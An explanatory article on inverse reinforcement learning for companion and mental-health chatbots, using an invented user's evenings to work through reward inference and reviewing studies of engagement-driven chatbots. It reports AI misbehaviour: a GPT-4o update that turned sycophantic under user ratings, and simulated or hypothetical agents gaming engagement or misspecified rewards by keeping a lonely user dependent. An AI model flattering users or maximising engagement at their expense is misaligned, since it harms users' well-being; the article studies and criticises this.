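# Inferring what people value from their behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning in mental health and companionship

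## Learning a reward function from behaviour instead of writing it by hand

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function that would explain the behaviour of an agent, which can be a person, an animal or a program. A reward function gives a number to each situation and action, higher when things are better for the agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. Economists use a closely related method, dynamic discrete choice, to estimate preferences from people's choices over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the two fields started separately and ended up with much the same mathematics.

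If developers of software that talks to people about their lives can't write down what is good for a particular person, they might hope to learn it from how that person acts. Langley, Cirstea and colleagues (2022) argue in *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* that AI used in treating conditions such as depression and dementia would have to infer people's mental states, and they identify preference learning as an area of particular interest.

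### A day as a Markov decision process

Most work on IRL describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An ordinary day for Ana, an invented office worker who lives alone, illustrates the parts of an MDP.

The *states* are the situations Ana can be in, such as at the bus stop, at her desk, or at home in the evening. The *actions* are the things she can do in each state. The *transitions* are the probabilities of what comes next, given the state and the action. For example, if she leaves the house at ten past eight, she might catch the bus three times in four and otherwise be late. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. If it matters that Ana quarrelled with a friend last week, the modeller has to include the quarrel in the state, because the model can't explain her behaviour by anything the state leaves out.

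The *reward function* gives a number to each pair of state and action. The *discount factor*, written gamma (γ) and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later: a reward t steps away counts for γ to the power t of its size. With γ = 0.9 per day, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes tomorrow and as about 4.8 if it comes in a week. A *policy*, finally, is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state, or with what probability. The value of a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from following it,

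V = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. An optimal policy is one that makes V as large as possible from every state.

Suppose Ana can go to bed or watch another episode late at night. The episode is worth +2 tonight, but the tiredness it causes is worth −3 tomorrow. Going to bed is worth 0 on both days. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, watching is worth 2 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.7, so the optimal policy is to go to bed. With γ = 0.5, watching is worth 2 − 0.5 × 3 = +0.5, so the optimal policy is to stay up. The reward function is the same in both cases, so an observer who sees only that her light is still on at midnight has to assume something about γ before concluding anything about what she likes.

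### Why designers write proxies

For some tasks, the reward function is easy to write. In chess, as Rawat and Rust note, it is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and programs that learn from this reward by playing against themselves have surpassed every human player. But nobody has a comparable rule for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, examples Rawat and Rust take from earlier work on learning from human preferences.

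Driving shows why it is hard to write a reward function by hand. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway, with a reward of +1 for an action that brings its speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for an action that does the opposite. This reward leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, and each addition needs a weight, which the designer has to find by trial and error. Jordan Alexander, in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), asks the reader to imagine deciding exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. Most drivers handle that trade-off every day but could not put a number on it.

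Designers often settle for a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. A learning program needs a number after every step, perhaps millions of times, but the outcome the designer cares about may appear only months later or in a form that no sensor records. For example, the maker of a companion app may want its users to be less lonely by spring, but the app's log contains minutes of use, messages and return visits, together called engagement.

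A good proxy rises and falls with the thing it stands for, at least over the range of behaviour the designer had in mind. But a program that gets good at raising the proxy may leave that range. In an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its optimal policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely. Rewarding engagement can fail in a similar way, because keeping a person unwell can score better than helping them.

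### The inverse problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour in an extended abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates his formulation. The observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour over time and in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent could sense, and a model of the environment, and uses them to determine the reward function that the agent is optimising.

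To apply the formulation to Ana, the observer needs to know what she did, what she was aware of when she did it, and how her world responds to each action she could have taken, including the ones she didn't take. The last two inputs are easy to overlook.

Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell formulated the problem in terms of MDPs. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) defines it as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Arora and Doshi later defined it similarly, as finding the reward function that best explains a set of recorded sequences of states and actions, given an MDP without its reward function. The assumption of optimality matters because a method that treats every action as the best one available will interpret any mistakes the agent makes as preferences.

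Ng and Russell, as quoted by Alexander, call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", which is their reason for inferring it instead of just recording what the agent does. A policy fits one environment. Arora and Doshi point out that if the transitions change slightly, the old policy may be useless, with no straightforward way to repair it. The reward function still applies because the agent's goal is the same, and a program can compute a new policy from it.

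Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that researchers could not tell from past data how people would respond to a lower one. In a 2022 study that Rawat and Rust describe, Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what the same people would do under other taxes. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most Danes better off, raised total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A record of who bought which car would not have been enough to produce these results, but they are simulated and hold only if preferences stay the same when taxes change.

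The method has also worked at scale. Arora and Doshi recount an early success in which researchers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of the flight, and used the resulting reward function to teach a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. According to Rawat and Rust, the largest published application is in Google Maps, where a reward function with 360 million parameters, inferred from 110 million trips, improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Both cases are favourable, because the pilot was an expert and it is fairly certain that a driver on the way to work wants to arrive. It is much less clear what a lonely person wants from the way they spend an evening, or how skilled they are at getting it.

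### Copying, rating and inferring

The simplest form of imitation learning skips the reward function. The program learns which action the person takes in each state and copies it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, compares this with inferring a reward function, using the example of an expert's routes through a city. A copied policy reproduces the turn the expert took at each junction, while an inferred reward function might instead capture the expert's avoidance of tolls and steep hills, which still helps in choosing a route when a bridge closes.

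Copying has one advantage because, as Rawat and Rust note, it does not require assuming that the person's actions are the best available, or even sensible. IRL has to assume some link between what people want and what they do, because otherwise their behaviour would not be evidence of what they want.

People seem able to infer what others value rather than only copy what they do. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (Collette, Pauli and colleagues, 2017), 43 volunteers watched two other players choose between slot machines that paid out in food. The volunteers never saw the food, but they knew beforehand that one player shared their tastes and the other had different ones. They occasionally played the machines themselves. Copying the second player would have got them the food they liked least. The volunteers picked their own best machine about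 equally often after watching either player, though they did somewhat worse overall with the player whose tastes differed. A model of inverse inference fitted their choices better than a model of imitation, even after the researchers adjusted the imitation model so it could reverse what it learned from a dissimilar player.

The experiment is easier than the companion app's problem, however, because the volunteers already knew what the players liked and had to infer what the machines paid. The app has to infer what Ana likes.

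Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers have used to train many chat assistants, is closer to IRL because it does learn a reward function, but it uses different evidence. People look at outputs of the system, typically two answers to the same question, and mark the one they prefer. A reward model learns to predict those judgements, and the developers then train the assistant to score well on it. IRL instead learns from what a person does in the course of their own life. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) treats IRL as one kind of reward modelling, with behaviour as the feedback, and notes that such feedback can be inefficient: telling a machine to make coffee every morning at eight is far easier than making the coffee oneself for several days while the machine watches.

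In a companion app, users' ratings and their choices are evidence of different things. A thumbs-up from Ana is evidence that she liked a reply, but it doesn't show whether she wants to spend her evenings reading replies. Her choice between the app and the telephone gives some indirect evidence of that.

### Whose reward function

"IRL for companion chatbots" can mean two different projects. In one, the system observes the user's behaviour to learn what the user values, so that it can serve those values. Russell later built a general approach to AI on this project. The *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book Human Compatible* quotes his principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

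In the other project, the observed agent is the chatbot. An auditor records its replies in many situations and asks what reward function would explain them, for instance whether it behaves as though longer conversations were the goal. Both projects could use the same chat log, but Ana's messages would be the behaviour to explain in the first and part of the state the app responds to in the second. Unlike someone studying Ana, the auditor can also repeat the same situation a thousand times with one detail changed.

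Learning what people value does not commit anyone to helping them. Ramachandran and Amir mention poker programs that win more against fallible human opponents by learning what those opponents care about. Arora and Doshi list an application in which the learner infers the preferences of guards on patrol to get past them undetected. An accurate reward function for Ana would be as useful for selling her things as for looking after her. How it is used depends on the objective of the system using it, which IRL does not supply.

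### Ana's evenings

Ana is lonely. Each evening at home, she either chats with a companion app or calls a friend. Over ten evenings, she chats on eight and calls on two. What does she value?

This is barely a problem for imitation learning. The estimated policy is "chat with probability 0.8", and it will predict the eleventh evening fairly well as long as nothing changes.

The two calls are hard for IRL to explain. Rawat and Rust explain that in an MDP whose state is fully known, the optimal policy almost always picks a single action in each state. If every evening were the same and Ana always did what was best by her own standards, she would chat with the app on all ten evenings or on none. Economists usually assume that she sees something the observer doesn't. Perhaps the friend was free on only two evenings and Ana called both times, which would mean she prefers the friend whenever the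 friend is available. Or perhaps the evenings were alike and Ana chooses a little erratically, in which case the eight chats suggest that she likes the app better. She may also find the first minute of a phone call so hard that she keeps putting it off at night and regrets it each morning. Eight chats and two calls are compatible with all three explanations.

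## Why engagement is a poor objective for companionship and mental health

An app built to maximise engagement only has to find the replies after which Ana stays longer or comes back sooner. It doesn't have to work out which explanation of her evenings is right, because its score is the same whether she prefers the app, can't reach her friend or dreads phone calls.

The case for giving the app an inferred reward function instead runs in four steps:

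1. What matters in companionship and mental health, such as recovery or less loneliness, comes late and is hard to measure.
2. A short-run signal put in its place comes apart from it once a system optimises the signal.
3. People's behaviour carries information about what they value.
4. So developers should infer the objective from behaviour instead of writing it by hand.

The first two steps are claims about proxies. Simulations support them, and trials with people do so less consistently. The move to the fourth step is the weakest part of the argument, because a developer who accepts everything before it could also decide to measure well-being directly.

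### Outcomes that come too late to train on

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the makers of chat assistants should offer a mode optimised for users' long-term well-being. They have in mind outcomes such as less regret, better relationships and steady progress towards a goal, which may appear days or weeks after a conversation, when the platform is no longer collecting data on the user. When the only signal comes that late, it is hard to determine which of the program's many earlier actions led to it. This is known as the credit-assignment problem.

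Suppose Ana chats on twenty evenings in a month, the app sends thirty replies each time, and she then fills in a loneliness questionnaire. Training has to divide that one score among 600 replies, though a new job or a bout of flu may also have affected it. A rating button, by contrast, can supply a score for each reply. Anderson and colleagues argue that training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful, such as engagement or how supportive a reply feels.

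Researchers at Google call the result alignment myopia, a narrow focus on what users prefer now with too little attention to later consequences. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on both short-term and long-term effects. For people's social lives, the near-term benefits include companionship, relief from social anxiety and a chance to rehearse a difficult conversation. The long-term risks include withdrawal, weaker social skills and less patience with the friction of dealing with other people. Ratings reflect the benefits at once, but most of the losses would occur in parts of a person's life that the app doesn't record. Denton and colleagues do not blame training methods alone, and they note that deliberate use alongside other support can do lasting good.

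Although well-being is very hard to measure after each reply, it is fairly easy to measure every month. Psychologists have validated questionnaires for loneliness, depression and general well-being that take a few minutes to complete.

### What optimisation does to the signal

*Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment* (Adorno, Moharir and Kandala, ICLR 2026 workshop) simulates loneliness that drifts over time, with repeated short-term comfort adding to a harm variable that accumulates. It compares agents trained on engagement with agents trained on long-term well-being. The agents trained on engagement learned policies that prioritised immediate relief and did not improve the underlying loneliness.

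Adorno and colleagues built the harm from repeated comfort into their simulation, so the result can't show that comfort harms real people. It does support the claim that if comfort causes harm that builds up, training an agent on engagement gives it no incentive to avoid that harm.

If an app maximises minutes of use, a longer planning horizon can make it a worse companion. Suppose the app can spend this evening comforting Ana, which takes 50 minutes, or helping her rehearse a call to her friend, which takes 60. If it comforts her, she comes back tomorrow for another 50 minutes. If they rehearse, she calls the friend tomorrow and doesn't open the app. An app that counts only tonight's minutes will help her rehearse, since 60 is more than 50. An app that also counts tomorrow's minutes, with discount factor γ, compares 50 + 50γ with 60, so it comforts her whenever γ is above 0.2. The app with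 the longer horizon is the worse companion because it counts Ana's call to her friend as a lost evening of use. Denton and colleagues and Anderson and colleagues therefore ask for a change in the quantity that the system adds up, as well as a longer horizon.

### Maslow's gridworld

*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) presents a fuller model. An artificial agent lives on a grid and has five needs from Maslow's hierarchy: physiological needs, safety, love and belonging, esteem, and self-actualisation. Each need's satisfaction level drops by a fixed amount at every step, and the need counts as unmet when that level falls below a threshold. The agent always attends to its lowest unmet need.

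At the start, no need is met and the agent wanders at random. When it reaches a square that serves its current need, it stays until that need is fully met or a lower need becomes pressing. It remembers the squares it has found, and when the need returns, it goes back to the most attractive of them, taking distance into account.

Each square has a *salience*, which is how attractive it is to the agent, and a *replenishment rate*, which is how quickly it satisfies the need. The agent chooses squares by salience, but its success depends on their replenishment rates. In what Lehman calls the supportive environment, the two are proportional, so the agent is drawn to what helps it. The adversarial environment adds belonging squares with high salience and low replenishment, which represent products engineered to hold people's attention.

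A simple example shows how these squares harm the agent. Suppose belonging takes 10 units to fill and the agent has to eat every 30 steps. An ordinary square that supplies one unit per step fills belonging in 10 steps, leaving 20 for esteem and self-actualisation. A square that supplies a quarter of a unit per step would need 40, so the agent has to eat before belonging is full and has no time for the higher needs. The agent now spends three times as long on belonging, which a usage counter would record as an improvement.

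Lehman measured flourishing as the average number of needs met. Flourishing was significantly lower and engagement significantly higher in the adversarial environment. Averaged over 40 runs, flourishing fell further as the extra squares replenished more slowly.

In a second experiment, Lehman started from the supportive environment and used an optimisation process to adjust the number, salience and replenishment rate of the belonging squares. Optimising for flourishing produced attractive squares that filled the need quickly, and engagement rose as a by-product. Optimising for engagement raised both measures at first, but the process then settled on large numbers of attractive squares that did little to fill the need, and flourishing fell. This is worrying for real products because a check during the early phase would have shown that engagement tracked flourishing well.

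The agent's policy is fixed, so it never learns that the engineered squares leave it unsatisfied, though a person might. Lehman describes the results as intuitive given the assumptions and does not claim that Maslow's hierarchy is literally true.

### Ratings and the GPT-4o update

User ratings can fail as an objective in the same way engagement does. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, because it had become sycophantic. OpenAI said that user ratings had contributed to the problem. Anderson and colleagues cite OpenAI's rollbacks of overly flattering updates as a sign that sycophancy is not an edge case.

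One definition of sycophancy is unjustified agreement or endorsement. When raters reward affirmation, a model can learn to treat sympathy with a feeling and agreement with a belief as the same thing. If Ana says that her friend has stopped caring about her, "that sounds painful" expresses sympathy, while "you're right, she has" endorses Ana's belief without any knowledge of the friend. Ana might rate both replies highly that night, but the second makes her less likely to call her friend.

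Anderson and colleagues also note that users complained when the assistant was too affirming and again when it became cold. The rollback is good evidence that ratings can make a widely used model behave in ways its developer doesn't want. It is weaker evidence about well-being, since a rollback doesn't measure how users were doing.

### What the trials with people found

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the larger experiments, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT, including text and voice, and different instructions for using it over four weeks. They measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

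The revised paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this finding is observational because the trial did not randomise amount of use. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonely people may use the chatbot more. The teams' summary, MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, states that the study cannot establish whether time spent or personal factors caused the outcomes.

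A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), examined ordinary use of the product. The researchers ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. They compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of that mode on at least one day. Emotional cues were more common in the power users' conversations. Power users were also slightly more likely to regard ChatGPT as a friend, though only a minority in either group did. The survey differences were small, and the respondents had volunteered.

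Phang and colleagues also report that, in the trial, voice was associated with better well-being after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. That result deserves less weight than the lack of effect from the assigned conditions. Participants chose how long to talk, so adjusting for duration can bring back the self-selection that random assignment removed.

The link between heavy use and loneliness is a problem for a developer who optimises engagement, whichever causes the other. If use makes people lonelier, the objective rewards harm, and if loneliness drives use, it rewards leaving people lonely.

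*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a causal test by controlling the chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour. The researchers used a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that can be added or subtracted at a chosen strength. Adding it made the model, Llama 3.1 70B, show more humour, disclose more about "itself" and claim more emotions and experiences. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomised whether they discussed personal and emotional topics or UK policy.

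The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. The first five differences are in points on 100-point scales, and the last two are in standard deviations (SD). Brackets show 95% confidence intervals where the paper states them.

| Outcome | Difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 (5.4 to 9.5) | Advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 |
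| How helpful it was | +0.2 (−1.9 to 2.3) | Difference stayed flat |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 (3.2 to 8.5) | Compared at the end, allowing for the starting level |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) | Compared at the end, allowing for the starting level |
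| Social health | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) | Compared at the end, allowing for the starting level |

People's enjoyment of the warmer AI faded while their attachment to it grew. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a distinction from addiction research. They classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimated that one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When relationship-seeking AI was combined with emotional conversations, it was one extra person in every 11. They measured "wanting" as sadness when conversations ended, and most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of it may be ordinary regret that something was ending.

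Developers usually collect preference judgements for training from single interactions. The warm versions' lead shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, so first-session judgements overstated their later advantage nearly threefold.

Appeal and attachment both peaked at half the maximum strength of relationship-seeking that Kirk and colleagues tested, and the warmest version put people off. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model sat at a little over a quarter of the maximum strength, so the models were moving towards the peak. Either deliberate design or selection by user preferences would produce that trend.

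The trial did not find that warm AI damages well-being. The interval for emotional health rules out an average effect much larger than 0.05 standard deviations (SD) in either direction. People who discussed emotional topics ended up in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 SD, but they were no worse off than the 1,506 people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest an opportunity cost instead of direct harm, although they did not randomise people between the two studies.

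The trial tested a trait that engagement training would plausibly favour, not an engagement-maximising app. The researchers fixed how much people used the AI, and none of the five versions had been trained to keep people talking. The participants came from a general population, so the results may not carry over to people in crisis or to users whom a system identifies as easy to influence.

Other research, such as *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), finds a benefit. In the literature that Denton and colleagues review, people who already have a moderate social network can gain from AI companions in the long run, including through less chronic loneliness. The literature review in *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), a study of types of companion user, describes the opposite for heavy, emotionally dependent users, especially those with little human support.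 If both accounts are right, an hour with the app could be good for a colleague of Ana's with a full social calendar and bad for Ana. A single engagement target or a single cap on use would be wrong for one of them. This difference between users is a better reason to learn a personal objective than any average effect in the trials.

### Reading behaviour better than a usage counter does

Kirk and colleagues' trial also bears on the third premise, that behaviour is informative. At the end, participants could choose to say goodbye to their AI, which took some time. Forty-four percent did, and their sadness when conversations ended averaged 65.6 out of 100, compared with 35.9 for the others. Saying goodbye was therefore a sign of attachment, but people can be attached to an AI without being better off. People may also have said goodbye for different reasons. Goodbyes were more common with the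 coldest version of the AI, and 15.8% of those who said goodbye to it felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

Maximising engagement already relies on a crude reading of behaviour. It assumes that if people freely stay, staying must be good for them. This is the logic of revealed preference, which takes what a person chooses as what they prefer. Lehman puts standard IRL algorithms in the same category as recommender systems that maximise engagement, because both assume that users choose well.

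When the agent in Maslow's gridworld passes an ordinary belonging square to reach a more salient one, an IRL algorithm that treats every choice as optimal would give the salient square the higher reward. The inferred reward would then reflect salience rather than value, and a system that optimized it would supply more of the squares that hold the agent back. Lehman suggests using the gridworld to test more complex IRL algorithms meant to recover the true reward function of an agent that chooses imperfectly.

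Such an algorithm could use the order of events. The agent moves on to esteem after filling its need at an ordinary belonging square, but soon looks for belonging again after spending time at an engineered one. An engagement score measures only total time spent, so it does not capture this difference.

Ana's ten evenings may contain the same information. Suppose she normally chats for 50 minutes, but only for 20 on the evening after each of her two calls. By the usage counter, each call reduces usage by 80 minutes, 50 on the night of the call and 30 on the next. A model that includes loneliness in the state could explain this drop as relief that lasted into the following day. Or perhaps Ana had told her friend all her news and had less left to say. Several reward functions can fit the same evenings, and an algorithm that can treat some of her choices as mistakes needs a model of how she makes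 mistakes. IRL improves on engagement only to the extent that it handles both problems.

### Writing a better reward, or measuring well-being

Even if IRL can do better than counting minutes, some fixes may not require a model of what Ana values. Raedler, Swaroop and Pan (2025) argue in *AI Companions Are Not The Solution To Loneliness* that many of the harms observed with AI companions are foreseeable and preventable results of design choices.

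Another option is to keep writing the reward by hand, but more carefully. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible* (2025) proposes this for systems that personalise health and behavioural support. The framework is a constrained MDP, in which the system maximises one expected total while keeping others within set limits. The system pursues engagement and adherence to the programme, subject to requirements for emotional fit and safety. Its reward function balances short-term engagement against long-term well-being. Including engagement is sensible because people need to keep using a support programme to benefit from it.

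The weights are hard to choose. In the two-evening example, suppose that rehearsing and then making the call would lower Ana's loneliness by 2 points on some scale, while two evenings of comfort would leave it unchanged. If the designer values each point at w minutes of use, comfort scores 100 and the call scores 60 + 2w, so the app helps her call only if w is above 20. The designer has to decide whether a one-point drop in loneliness is worth more than 20 minutes in the app, and it is hard to say why the minutes should count at all beyond what they do for Ana.

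The more serious competitor to IRL is measuring well-being directly. Adorno and colleagues take their simulation to motivate "reward inference or well-being objectives", so their result is a reason to drop engagement but not a reason to prefer IRL to direct measurement. Anderson and colleagues choose well-being objectives. In their proposed mode, the developer would train and test the assistant on delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals. Users would opt in, choose whether the assistant simply complies or challenges them, and keep the right to overrule it.

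Using questionnaires from the roughly 1,800 people who completed the month, Kirk and colleagues could detect a difference of 0.06 SD between conversation topics. That is precise enough to choose between two versions of an app. But it doesn't help in deciding what to say to Ana tonight, because her monthly score can't be traced to particular evenings, whereas her behaviour provides new evidence every day.

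A developer could therefore combine the two approaches by inferring a reward function from daily behaviour, then running a trial to see whether people who use a system built on it are less lonely after some months. Without the trial, nobody would know whether the inferred reward function was any better than engagement. However, Lehman points out that optimising a fixed, direct measure of flourishing tends to expose what the measure leaves out, and that a system that acts on a general idea of what is good for people can become paternalistic or manipulative.

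A learned reward function is also a proxy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how common methods tend to give high reward to situations that people value only for what they lead to. The paper gives a simple example in which even slightly confusing means with ends causes severe misalignment.

Suppose Ana has quarrelled with her friend, and a call to make up would be worth 10 to her, once. Planning the call is worth nothing in itself. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per evening, an evening of planning followed by the call has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Suppose the learner correctly gives the call a reward of 10, but also gives each evening of planning a reward of 1.8, a fifth of that 9. Planning once and then calling now scores 1.8 + 9 = 10.8, while planning every evening and never calling scores 1.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 18. An app that optimises this learned reward will keep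 Ana planning the call indefinitely, and its engagement figures will be high.

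## How a reward function is fitted to observed choices

Every IRL algorithm needs a way to test whether a reward function fits the observed behaviour, and a way to choose among those that do. The earliest algorithms accept a reward function only if the observed actions are the best available under it. Later algorithms allow for a person who sometimes takes the worse option, which is necessary to fit Ana's mixture of chats and calls.

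### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Take an MDP with a finite list of states and a reward that depends only on the state. Let R be the list of rewards, P₁ the table of transition probabilities under the action the person takes, and Pₐ the table under another action a. As The Gradient sets out, the policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

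(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R equals R + γP₁R + γ²P₁²R + …, the value of each state if the person keeps acting as observed. The inequality therefore requires the observed action to lead to states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those reached by any other action.

Suppose Ana chats every evening. Let an evening in the app be worth c and an evening on the phone be worth f. Chatting from tomorrow onwards is worth c/(1 − γ), while calling tomorrow and then going back to the app is worth f + γc/(1 − γ). The difference is c − f, so the inequality reduces to c ≥ f. Rewards of 1 for chatting and −1 for calling satisfy it, as do 0.001 and 0. Zero for both also satisfies it, because every choice is then equally good.

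Because the inequality is linear in R, a computer can search the permitted rewards efficiently with linear programming. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the R that maximises

Σ over states of (value of the observed action − value of the next-best action) − λ × (sum of the absolute rewards),

with a cap on the size of any single reward. The first part favours rewards that clearly separate the observed policy from its rivals. The penalty, with a strength λ that the modeller chooses, favours rewards that are zero in most states.

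With two states and a cap of 1, the programme for Ana maximises 2(c − f) − λ(|c| + |f|). If λ is below 2, the solution is c = 1 and f = −1. If λ is above 2, both are zero. The cap and the penalty alone determine the size of these values, so they would be the same whether Ana mildly preferred the app or couldn't bear the telephone.

This method does worse on her real record, in which she calls on two evenings and chats on eight. If the evenings are alike, both actions must be optimal in the same state, which forces c = f regardless of how much more often she chats.

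### Matching what the person gets

Ng and Russell's paper also covers the more realistic case in which the observer has a finite set of recorded sequences, or trajectories, instead of a complete policy. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the paper's algorithm for this case as not very practical, but an important first step. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) developed the idea into a method with a guarantee.

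They describe each state by *features*, numbers between 0 and 1 such as whether a car is in the middle lane, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, w · φ(s). Here φ(s) is the list of features of state s and w the list of unknown weights. A policy's *feature expectations* are the discounted totals of each feature that it produces on average,

μ = expected value of (φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …),

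and the value of the policy is then w · μ. If two policies have feature expectations within a distance ε of each other, their values differ by at most ε, whatever the true weights are (provided that the absolute weights add up to no more than 1). A program can therefore do about as well as the person without knowing what the person wants. It finds such a policy in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
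2. Find the weights under which the person outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is below ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds, when some mixture of the listed policies has feature expectations within ε of the person's.

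For Ana, let the two features be "evening in the app" and "evening on the phone", with γ = 0.9 per evening. If she goes on chatting eight times in ten, her feature expectations are 8 and 2. A policy of always chatting has 10 and 0, and a policy of always calling has 0 and 10. A program can match Ana's feature expectations by choosing one of these policies at random at the start, with probability 0.8 for always chatting and 0.2 for always calling, and then keeping to it. She and the program both score 8 if she values only the app, at 1 per evening, and 2 if she values only the calls at the same rate. Because their scores are equal in both cases, the match can't be used to tell which she values.

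Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function. This hardly matters for a driving program that is supposed to drive as well as its teacher. But a companion app is supposed to improve Ana's evenings, and the algorithm guarantees only evenings as good, by her own standards, as the ones she already has.

### Allowing for mistakes

Ramachandran and Amir replaced the requirement of optimality with a probability. In their model, the person takes action a in state s with probability

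P(a | s) = exp(αQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(αQ(s, a′)),

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking a now and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all the available actions a′. This is Boltzmann rationality. The coefficient α expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. At α = 0 she chooses at random, and as α grows she almost always takes the best action.

Ana's evenings are a one-step case. Treat each evening as a separate choice, set α to 1, and call the difference in value between chatting and calling g. The chance that she chats is then 1/(1 + exp(−g)). The likelihood of eight chats in ten evenings is highest when this chance equals 0.8, so exp(g) = 0.8/0.2 = 4 and

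g = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

In the fitted reward function, a chat's reward is 1.39 higher than a call's. With α = 2, the same evenings give 2g = ln 4, so g is 0.69. The data fix only the product of α and g, so an Ana who cares a good deal about the difference but chooses carelessly is indistinguishable from one who cares half as much and chooses twice as consistently. The 1.39 is a preference measured in units of her own noise, and comparing it with another user's 1.39 requires assuming that the two are equally erratic.

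Ramachandran and Amir then apply Bayes' theorem. They start from a *prior*, a probability for each reward function before seeing any behaviour, and multiply it by the likelihood of the observed actions. The result is a *posterior* distribution, which keeps every reward function in play with a weight:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ exp(α × sum of Q over the observed actions) × P(R).

The formula leaves out a normalising constant. For Ana's single choice, the whole calculation can be done by hand. If the prior treats every chance of chatting between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, then after eight chats in ten evenings there is a 95% probability that g lies between about −0.1 and 2.7, and a 3% probability that it is negative, meaning that she prefers calling. Ten evenings are too few to estimate g precisely, and the single best estimate of 1.39 does not show this uncertainty.

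The modeller has to supply the prior, which matters most when data are scarce. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated near zero when most states have negligible rewards, and one with peaks at both ends of the range when a few goal states matter a great deal. They also show that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of theirs. If the observer knows the whole policy and the policy is optimal, Ng and Russell's linear programme gives the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which is concentrated near zero.

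For larger problems, the posterior can't be calculated directly, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves through the space of reward functions in small steps and spends more time where the posterior is higher. Each step needs the Q values for a new reward function, which normally means solving the MDP again. PolicyWalk reduces this computation by starting from the previous step's optimal policy, since a small change in rewards usually changes the optimal policy very little.

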